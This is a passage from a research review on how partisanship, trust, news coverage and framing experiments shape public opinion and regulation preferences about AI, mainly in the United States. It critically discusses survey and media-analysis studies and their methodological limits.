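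Republicans have warmed to AI companies, but the reasons are less clear. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of the industry may be reassuring his supporters. It also points out that younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs, which would widen the partisan gap even without cues from politicians. Democrats have not turned against AI as a bloc. In the same polling, 35% of them said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

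A leader's politics can affect how the public views a company. Tesla, Musk's car maker, fell from 8th place in the Harris reputation ranking in 2021 to 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025, and Republicans came to view it more favourably than Democrats did. Axios (2025) attributes the decline to Musk's political activism. The Harris Poll listed Tesla among the companies whose reputations improved most in 2026, so the damage may fade when the leader attracts less attention. SpaceX's reputation declined similarly in 2025, before it absorbed Musk's AI company.

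Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, in which voters said by 54% to 15% that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely. This suggests that a billionaire's public endorsement could put off some of the people it is meant to persuade, although some respondents may have pictured only the executives they disliked. It doesn't show that executives lack influence, because lobbying and campaign advertising can work without voters' approval. In the same poll, more voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI they were asked about, including large contracts for technology companies in law enforcement and immigration.

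### Whether trust changes views on regulation

If trust affects which AI rules people want, anyone who can change that trust can indirectly change policy views. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between trust and policy views in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 Americans. They treated trust in governments, in AI companies, and in AI systems such as chatbots separately. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, although Republicans trusted it more than Democrats did.

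Bullock and colleagues then tested how well each kind of trust predicted support for slowing AI development. Perceived risk, in the last row of the table, combines fears of harm to oneself, the country and future generations with fear of human extinction. Each figure is the change in support for a slowdown, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

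| Predictor of support for a slowdown | On its own | With the other kinds of trust | With perceived risk as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.05 | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | +0.60 | not included | +0.49 |

In this study, people who trusted companies more wanted less regulation. Trust in government, on its own, had almost no relation to support for a slowdown. It was linked to greater support only in comparisons of people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI systems, and similar ages, incomes and political leanings. The usual summary of the study, that people who trust government want more regulation, omits this qualification.

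People who trusted the government more also tended to trust AI companies more (a correlation of 0.50), but the two kinds of trust were associated with opposite views on slowing down AI. A campaign that raised confidence in government and industry together might therefore leave support for regulation roughly unchanged.

Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government by averaging answers to one direct question about trust and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used the direct question alone, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Believing that regulation can work may matter more here than trusting the people who would regulate AI.

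Results were broadly similar for a tougher policy, a ban on some kinds of advanced AI. Trust in government was again associated with more support (0.20), and trust in AI systems with less (−0.39). Trust in companies had a weaker negative link with support, which disappeared once the analysis included perceived risk.

These figures don't show that trust shaped people's policy views. Policy views could instead have shaped trust, since people who want a ban have a reason to believe that governments could enforce one, and people who dislike regulation have a reason to think well of the companies it would restrict. An alarming news story could also change both at once. And because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, a passing mood or a habit of agreeing with statements can make the answers correlate.

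Even the shrinking coefficients in the last column can be explained in two ways. Distrust of companies may make AI seem more dangerous to people, which may then make them want a slowdown. Or people who already find AI dangerous may, for that reason, both distrust the companies and want a slowdown. Both explanations would produce the same coefficients. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes with these data, and call for experiments.

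American Democrats' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has collapsed since 2024. In early 2026, 74% of them doubted that ability, yet 77% told the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little. If confidence in government made people want regulation, Democrats' support for it should have fallen too. Many of those with low confidence may be complaining about the government's inaction.

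Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, compared four explanations for Americans' opinions of AI: trust, how people cope with the threats they see in it, which media they use and what they know. They surveyed 981 adults, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. Trust was the strongest predictor, followed by coping, media use and knowledge. The kinds of trust that mattered were trust in AI corporations and trust in science. The study measured opinions of AI, not of its regulation. Liking AI and trusting the companies that make it are also nearly the same attitude, which partly explains the strong link between them.

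Media could still matter as much as trust or more, because they can change whom people trust. If a news channel convinced its viewers that AI companies were reckless, they would trust those companies less, and the effect would appear in an analysis like this one as an effect of trust. People also report what they watch and read inaccurately, which tends to weaken any measured link between media use and opinion. Li and colleagues did find that heavier users of social media and of liberal mass media had more positive opinions of AI, while people with more scientific knowledge had more negative ones. The finding on liberal media is surprising given how pessimistic Democrats have become, and it suggests that a party's supporters and the audience of its favourite outlets shouldn't be treated as the same people.

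### Ideology and regulation in other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

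Safety had the largest effect, raising a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Putting governments in charge raised it by only about three points. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

Two months later, Pew found that more Americans doubted the government (67%) than doubted AI companies (59%). This is consistent with the earlier American result if people expect the government to regulate badly but still don't want companies to write their own rules. Indians, by contrast, were the most likely in Pew's survey to trust their country to regulate AI, but they supported regulation least in Lundgren and Tallberg's, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4 in the United States. Differences between the samples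 may explain some of this. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, while Lundgren and Tallberg used an online panel in which 58% of the Indian respondents were highly educated before weighting.

Neither ideology nor trust in government or technology firms predicted whether people in the seven countries thought AI required regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no difference between left and right in support for government rules, although they had expected, before collecting the data, that people on the left would be more supportive.

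This seems to contradict the AIMS results on trust, but the two surveys used very different questions. Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", but slowing development or banning some systems is a much stronger measure. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in government in general, while the AIMS questions concerned AI in particular. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured ideology with three questions on economic matters such as income equality and public ownership. An American who favours low taxes but strongly dislikes Trump would count as right-wing on that measure, so the absence of an ideological divide doesn't rule out a partisan one.

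In Germany, support for AI regulation appears to divide by party. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which side people intended to vote for, and on whether they thought the EU's planned AI rules were adequate. Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others, and assumed that voting intention could influence views on AI but not the reverse. That is reasonable, since few Germans can have chosen a party because of AI in 2023. But a Social Democrat led the government at the time, so left-wing voters were also more likely to support the party in power.

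## How left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets cover AI

Opinion surveys rarely record what people have read or heard about AI. Researchers measure news coverage separately, through content analysis. They collect articles that match chosen search terms and dates, then classify each one by a fixed rule, such as which risk it mentions or how negative its wording is. They also rate the outlets by political leaning and compare the groups. Different choices in these steps have led to different conclusions about how much AI coverage differs between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

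Media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which examined 5,846 articles from widely read English-language publishers in the six months before and the six months after the launch. After the launch, articles linked AI more closely to dangers and risks. Experts and political leaders also became more central to the coverage, so their elite cues could reach more people.

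### How one large study worked

Allaham and colleagues, whose conditions for politicisation appeared earlier, carried out the most detailed comparison of how American outlets of different leanings report AI's risks. They worked in five steps:

1. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 40 keywords such as "chatbot" and "predictive policing". The search covered six countries from January 2022 to October 2024 and returned 921,057 web addresses. Keeping only established news sites left 178,172.
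2. Their software managed to retrieve the text of 31,252 articles, or 17.5%. The others had disappeared or sat behind paywalls and sign-up pages.
3. They had GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise every harmful one. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, 7,983 of them American.
4. The model then assigned each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks.
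5. For the American articles, they took each outlet's leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that sorts outlets into left, left-center, least biased, right-center and right.

To check the model, the researchers classified samples of 300 articles and 300 harms themselves. The model's agreement with them was 0.82 for recognising articles that described an effect and 0.90 for sorting harms, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those scores are good overall, but right-biased outlets published under 4% of the 12,385 articles. A random sample of 300 harms would contain only about a dozen from those outlets, too few to show whether the model tended to misclassify them.

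The study's percentages are shares of the articles that reported at least one harm. If a magazine published a hundred positive articles about AI and four about job losses, only those four would count, and job losses would appear to dominate its AI coverage. The percentages therefore show which harms outlets wrote about when they wrote about harm, but not whether left-leaning or right-leaning outlets were more worried.

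### Which risks the outlets reported

The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several.

| Risk category | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets | Difference (right minus left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% | −11.0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% | +6.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% | +11.2 |
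| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | −0.8 |

The first category includes lost jobs, inequality and the energy that data centres use. Right-center outlets mentioned these risks in 40.2% of their articles, more than any other group, and the widest difference was between them and another group on the right. The results therefore don't show that conservative media in general are less concerned about the economic damage AI might do.

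The mix of outlets in each group explains much of this. *Forbes* and *Fortune* published about four-fifths of the right-center articles, and business magazines naturally write about work and money. The right-biased group had only about 460 articles, more than half of them from Hot Air, a conservative blog, and NewsBusters, a website devoted to exposing liberal bias in the media. Fox News's website supplied at most 26. The "right" column therefore mostly reflects conservative commentary sites, and some of its emphasis on biased AI may come from NewsBusters' usual subject.

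The differences between the five groups were statistically significant in all seven risk categories. However, the test assumes that each article is independent. Articles from the same website share editors and an editorial line, so the test understates the uncertainty.

Left-biased and right-biased outlets sometimes raised opposite concerns about the same type of risk. In coverage of misuse, right-biased outlets reported that the government might "make AI woke" or use it to remove conservative thought from the internet, while left-biased outlets warned that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media" and spread baseless claims of voter fraud. In coverage of discrimination, right-biased outlets reported on Google's Gemini model, which had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and on the possibility that chatbots favoured the left. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage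 software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a facial recognition error that led police to arrest a woman eight months pregnant.

Coverage of AI safety differed in a less obviously partisan way. Left-biased outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with guardrails that users could easily break. Right-biased outlets wrote about AI that might escape human control or destroy humanity. Right-biased outlets were also more likely to discuss loneliness and the loss of real human relationships, while left-biased outlets described doctors who accepted AI's advice too readily. Allaham and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the coverage and did not count how often such language appeared, so the examples may not be typical.

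If the examples are typical, Republicans and Democrats may worry about different things, even though pollsters find similar levels of worry about AI in both parties. One person can be "more concerned than excited" about AI because they fear it will silence conservatives, and another because they fear it will discriminate against black borrowers. They might agree that the government should act but reject each other's bills.

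The economic figures also fit the surveys. Left-biased outlets gave economic and environmental harm more attention than right-biased outlets did, and Democrats in the Annenberg survey were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the economy. But editors may simply have matched their readers' views, and a Republican who reads *Forbes* would have seen a lot of coverage of economic harm.

### Whether liberal outlets are more negative

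*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) measured the tone of 7,840 articles that mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative than conservative-leaning ones. The articles appeared between May 2019 and May 2021 in outlets that included the liberal-leaning *New York Times* and *Guardian* and the conservative-leaning *Wall Street Journal* and *Daily Mail*, according to *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023).

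A program measured tone by counting emotional words. It subtracts the percentage of negative words in an article from the percentage of positive ones and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, as Neuroscience News' *Partisan Media Bias Shapes AI Sentiment* explains. The program can score thousands of articles in the same way, but it doesn't account for what the words refer to. A hopeful article about software that detects tumours will contain "cancer" and perhaps "death". An article about a racist lending algorithm will contain many negative words, whether or not its writer dislikes AI in general. Yi told Dolan that liberal media tend to be "more opposed to AI", but a word count can't support a claim that strong.

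Yi and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the difference. It seemed to come from liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would magnify social bias, such as racial and gender disparities. Concern about privacy and unemployment did not explain it. Coverage became more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. The researchers attribute this change to greater attention to social bias, which is plausible, but the pandemic and presidential election campaign during the same period could also have made coverage more negative.

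This finding seems to conflict with the later one that right-biased outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-biased ones. One reason is that Yi and colleagues looked for concern about disparities based on factors such as race, gender and income, while Allaham and colleagues' broader category included complaints that AI discriminates against conservatives. The studies also differed in the outlets they covered. *The Wall Street Journal* was one of the conservative papers in the earlier study, but it isn't among the five largest sources in any of the later study's political groups, probably because of its paywall. Conservatives may also have become more interested in AI bias once millions of people could question a chatbot about politics and post its answers.

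*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, found no sign that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets had moved further apart in tone, which would matter more for polarisation than a steady gap. Across 14,752 articles from 14 outlets over seven years, tone became slightly more negative, by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, and the decline was similar in left, centre and right outlets.

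In the thesis, Paluch also compared words that present the future as promising with words that present it as threatening. Unlike the first measure, this balance became more positive over time, and most of the increase came from centrist outlets. Coverage could therefore become more negative about current AI while becoming more hopeful about its future, which a single sentiment score would not show.

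Paluch did find a partisan difference around the launch of ChatGPT. Between the 30 days before and the 30 days after, the trend in tone turned upwards in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards in right-leaning ones. This result is less secure than the seven-year trend. For an earlier model, GPT-1, the same method produced an implausibly steep change in centrist outlets, equivalent to more than seven standard deviations in a month, which suggests that there were too few articles. The thesis covers only news articles that used the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses those that mention ChatGPT without the phrase. It also leaves out opinion pieces, so it can't show whether editorials changed at papers such as Bezos's *Washington Post*.

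### Why topic, tone and wording give different answers

Whether AI coverage looks politically divided can depend on how researchers analyze it. Suppose a left-leaning website reports that hiring software rejects black applicants, and a right-leaning one reports that it rejects white men. A researcher who sorts articles by topic will put both under discrimination, and a program that counts emotional words will probably score both as negative. Both descriptions are accurate, but only someone who reads the articles will see that the outlets accuse AI of opposite kinds of unfairness.

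British coverage of AI was becoming politicised, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), which analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

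Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, found few significant differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in 671 headlines from January to May 2023. They read the headlines and grouped them into six themes. The largest, "impending danger", held 37% of them, compared with 13% for the positive capabilities of AI. Danger headlines made up 47% of the total in *The Times*, 34% in *The Telegraph* and 32% in *The Guardian*, so the two right-leaning papers differed more from each other than *The Telegraph* did from the left-leaning *Guardian*.

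The two studies could both be right. British coverage may have become less divided after ChatGPT, when every paper was rushing to explain the same product. Roe and Perkins suggest that their smaller sample and short period might account for the contrast with the earlier study. Their themes are another likely cause. "Impending danger" would include both a headline about job losses and one about human extinction, so it shows how alarming a headline is but little about which danger it describes. Headlines also leave out most of an article's discussion of ethics or national security.

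The 2018 study also has some of the clearest evidence that technology figures shape what goes into AI news. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, six times as many as relied on government sources. Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles. An executive who appears that often can influence which aspects of AI people think about, even if the outlets quoting him have opposite politics. These figures predate ChatGPT, and political leaders have since become more prominent in the coverage, so industry's share may have fallen.

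In South Korea, the left-right divide looks closer to the one the first British study found. Dolan (2025) reports in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* that Mikyung Chang of Korea University compared 584 articles from two newspapers in the seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Two people coded each article by hand. The conservative *Chosun Ilbo* mostly presented AI as a source of economic growth and progress, while the progressive *Hankyoreh* more often presented it as a source of ethical problems and risks. Because the study covered only one newspaper on each side, the contrast could reflect the habits of the two newsrooms as much as ideology.

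How common a risk appears in the coverage also depends on how the categories are drawn. In a related preprint, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) extended their analysis to 27 countries and developed six categories from the news itself. They separated environmental harm from other societal harm, whereas the American study had grouped the environment with jobs and inequality. Societal risks were the most common category, existential risk was well behind in fifth place, and environmental harm was last. The American study's broader category could easily have given readers the impression that the press ran many stories about data centres and the climate. The mix of risks again varied with outlets' political leaning. The sample left out sites that Media Bias/Fact Check labels questionable or conspiratorial, where some of the most partisan writing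 about AI is likely to appear.

### Hostility and enthusiasm in conservative media

Conservative media contain some of the strongest support for AI companies and some of the strongest opposition to them. The studies above all analysed written news, but many conservatives learn about AI from podcasts and talk shows, where this disagreement is clearer.

*All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts with three other technology investors, is the clearest example of enthusiasm for AI. Its hosts tend to discuss AI as an investment and as a race that America must win. In July 2025 the podcast co-hosted the Washington event where Trump presented his AI plan. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of *War Room*, instead treats AI companies as a threat to workers and humanity. In 2025 he used his show to campaign against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

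Other hosts are harder to classify. In April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson, then at Fox News, that AI could destroy civilisation, and complained that developers were training chatbots to be politically correct. Allaham and colleagues found both worries in right-biased outlets. The mainstream press also covered the interview. Roe and Perkins quote a headline from *The Independent* about "TruthGPT", Musk's proposed alternative. Carlson interviewed Altman in 2025 and pressed him on who decides a chatbot's moral rules. Joe Rogan, who endorsed Trump in 2024 but isn't straightforwardly right-wing, has hosted both investors who want AI to advance quickly and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects it to end in catastrophe.

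Examples like these show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Counting how often each view appears might show that *War Room* is an exception or that Bannon's view dominates conservative talk shows. The count would need to weight outlets by audience, because an hour on Rogan's show reaches far more people than an article on a small conservative blog.

Hostility to AI doesn't always lead to support for regulation. People who worry that rich companies are replacing workers or building something they can't control have reason to want those companies restrained. But if they think officials want to make AI "woke", they also have reason to oppose a new regulator, which would give the government more power. A Republican who hears both arguments could distrust both the AI industry and its would-be regulators. That may help explain why many Republicans in the Annenberg survey were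 content with the amount of regulation, despite widespread concern about AI in their party.

Television is another gap in this research. Over roughly the decade to 2022, Fox News gave more airtime to the economy, taxes, immigration and terrorism, while MSNBC gave more to abortion and ethnicity, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Has Media Bias Become More Prevalent in Cable News*. Broadcast networks gave a larger share of their segments than cable channels did to less partisan subjects such as technology. Cable viewers may therefore have heard relatively little about AI before ChatGPT and had fewer earlier impressions to weigh against what they heard afterwards.

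The president's party may influence coverage more than the policy does. In *Media Bias Alert Two Different Narratives One Shared Fear*, AllSides, a company that rates media bias, compared how CNN and Fox News reported executive orders on AI by Joe Biden and Trump. It found that each outlet's tone changed with the party in power, although it considered the orders similar. AllSides judged selected coverage of a few events, and others might see larger differences between the orders. The change in tone resembles the way Republicans and Democrats swapped places in their doubts about the government.

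The large American samples end in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so they can't show whether coverage changed when he did. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that could help, which collects news in close to real time and uses language models to label its topics and political leaning. A record of coverage starting in late 2024 would show whether conservative outlets became friendlier to AI before or after Republican support for it overtook Democratic support in Jones's survey. If they changed only afterwards, they probably didn't start the shift in Republican opinion.

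## Experiments that change the message about AI

Analyses of news coverage can show that one outlet warns about lost jobs while another celebrates growth, but not whether either changes its readers' minds. Experimenters can find out by assigning messages at random, so self-selection can't explain differences in people's answers.

People in these experiments usually read one message once, with no rival message, and give their opinions minutes later. The results are therefore better evidence of how a message can affect people who are asked to read it than of how it affects people who come across it among other news.

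### One speech in three versions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of these experiments. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, finishing the day before the US presidential election. A control group of 3,304 read no statement. Everyone else read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician:

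- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". It promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

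None of the statements named a party. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so they probably read it more carefully than most people listen to a speech.

In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. People who read about both benefits and harms reacted more like those who read only about harms. All three statements, even the optimistic one, also slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Just hearing a politician discuss AI may make people feel that something should be done about it, which would be agenda-setting more than framing.

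The estimated effects varied by country. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, too little to distinguish from chance. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country, but the eight-point gap between the Italian and German estimates has a standard error of about three, so it may well be real. The optimistic statement clearly affected demand for intervention only in the United States, lowering it by 5.7 points.

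Respondents could also say whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement cut willingness by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one made no significant difference. The fall was largest among Americans, at 5.1 points for both the optimistic and balanced statements, and wasn't significant in Germany or Italy. It came mainly from people who had expressed no clear view beforehand of AI's effects on work. The optimistic statement may have given them less reason to act, and the balanced one may have left them unsure what to ask for.

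About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition.

The statements tended to shift people's demand for intervention away from what they already believed. The optimistic statement worked on pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues conclude that talking about AI reduces polarisation. Their index multiplies the share choosing the optimistic petition by the share choosing the pessimistic one, then by four, so it is 1 when people split evenly between the two and 0 when either gets no support. Compared with the control group, the index fell by 0.037 after the optimistic statement and 0.095 after the balanced one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

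This index measures the split between optimists and pessimists about technology, not the gap between parties. It also falls whenever one camp shrinks, even if nobody becomes more moderate. The balanced statement reduced willingness to sign the optimistic petition by 3.4 points, mostly because people chose to sign nothing instead. Part of the apparent shift toward the middle therefore came from people declining to sign.

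The effects on policy views didn't last. About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents answered a follow-up survey, and their demand for intervention no longer differed according to which statements they had read. With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points, but probably not a much larger one. By then, Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also given people other politics to think about.

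### Whether parties gain by raising the issue

Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why party leaders had said so little about AI. AI and automation took up a very small share of the Facebook posts and election programmes they sampled. A populist party wants an issue that splits the public into camps, but the public seemed to drift towards moderation on AI. The problem for established parties was that the pessimistic speech raised support for redistribution no more than the optimistic one did, so a centre-left party could frighten voters about AI without making its usual remedies more popular. Battiston and colleagues think parties were probably right to wait while the winners and losers were still unknown.

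The results don't fully support that conclusion. A politician who warned about AI would have raised demand for intervention by almost seven points without losing any petition signatures. Among people over 65, who vote reliably, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the matching petition by 7.7 points. Petitions also don't measure electoral advantage well, because a party can gain from an issue by making its opponent look careless or corrupt, and the experiment included no opponent.

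Data centres figured prominently in major races in the 2026 campaigns, Ortutay and Sanders reported. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, tested messages about AI to find which most "increases support for Democrats", according to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology, objects that the firm presented a party messaging exercise as a study of public opinion. Even if the criticism is fair, the exercise is evidence that some Democratic strategists thought AI could win votes as an issue.

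Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how they thought AI affected prices and workers' skills, then grouped people with similar patterns of answers. A significant portion thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs predicted support for delaying job losses rather than helping workers adapt, and they already followed party lines. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that politicians could therefore easily exploit the divisions. Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, it shows that the conditions for a partisan fight exist, but not that a campaign could start one.

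The 2026 campaigns contradict the prediction that politicians would keep quiet about AI, but parties may still gain little by speaking about it. Candidates talked about data centres, which use land and electricity in particular places, while the experiment tested statements about the national economy. A candidate could win votes by opposing a local data centre without the national party gaining anything on AI. The autumn polling is consistent with this, since few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Politicians may also have spoken up because of donors or their own convictions rather than to win votes.

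### News articles and environmental costs

Early framing experiments on AI used very short messages. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave some respondents a single sentence about AI making people safer and solving problems, and others a sentence about dangers that could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

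A longer text can have a larger effect. In an experiment from May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI in areas such as health care, jobs and education. The control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the benefit article improved people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the risk article worsened them by 0.80. The risk article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article didn't reduce it. Among readers of the risk article, agreement that scientists should understand the possible problems before releasing more AI applications rose by 0.31 points.

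The design probably exaggerates these effects somewhat. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The analysis covered 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If patient readers are easier to persuade, removing the impatient ones made the articles look more persuasive than they were.

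For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. They told some that AI could save energy and help monitor the environment, and others that it used large amounts of electricity and caused carbon emissions. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The positive message raised the belief that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative message lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 41.7 in the control group, rose by only 5.4 points after the negative message. It fell by 4.2 points after the positive one, which could be due to chance. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

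In both experiments, the messages changed what people believed about AI far more than what they wanted the government to do. This makes sense because a text about power consumption directly addresses whether AI harms the environment, while support for regulation also depends on whether people trust regulators and what they think rules would cost. Opinion moved more on policies that were closer to the message's subject. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the positive text described energy savings in buildings, and it raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

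Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs. Support for regulation changed only modestly on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. A warning that AI will take over white-collar work may have little effect on people who know less about technology, because they may not know what AI can do.

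### Prices as well as jobs

Most political argument about AI and the economy is about jobs. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, tested whether prices matter too, using a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe imaginary situations and vary several features of each at random. One scenario might have generative AI lowering prices but destroying jobs, and another might have offshoring (moving work abroad) raising prices but creating jobs at home. Because the features vary independently, researchers can calculate how much each one raises or lowers support. Lundgren and Tallberg took the same approach with their invented proposals on AI rules.

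Across all the scenarios, price changes affected people's views at least as much as employment changes did. One plausible reason is that everybody buys things, while many people don't expect to lose their own job to AI. But the comparison depends on the sizes of the changes the researchers chose, because a large price rise will naturally outweigh a small loss of jobs.

If prices matter this much, both sides of the regulation debate may be neglecting a strong message. Supporters of AI could promise cheaper goods, and opponents could blame data centres for higher electricity bills. Democrats in the Annenberg survey were already much more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, so the message about electricity bills might appeal most to people on the left.

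People preferred AI to offshoring as a source of economic change, and Democrats did so most clearly. Magistro and colleagues call this an emerging partisan divide. But a Democrat who dislikes AI can still prefer it to moving a factory abroad, so the result doesn't conflict with growing Democratic pessimism about AI.

### Whether talk of extinction works or distracts

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates existential risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that took this view. If the critics are right, executives who speculate about extinction in interviews make it easier to ignore existing problems such as biased hiring programs.

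Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present dangers, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

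The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, so the headlines didn't make people dismiss present dangers. Only the 0.18-point increase remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

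One result did suggest distraction: in the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they could expect a few striking results by chance, and after correction for multiple testing this one fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was +0.11, indistinguishable from zero, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

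There is good evidence that concern about one AI danger doesn't distract individuals from others, but individuals can rate as many dangers highly as they like. Editors and congressional committees have limited space and time, so they have to choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the effect of such concern on funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention as an open question.

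In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall and were at or near the bottom in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

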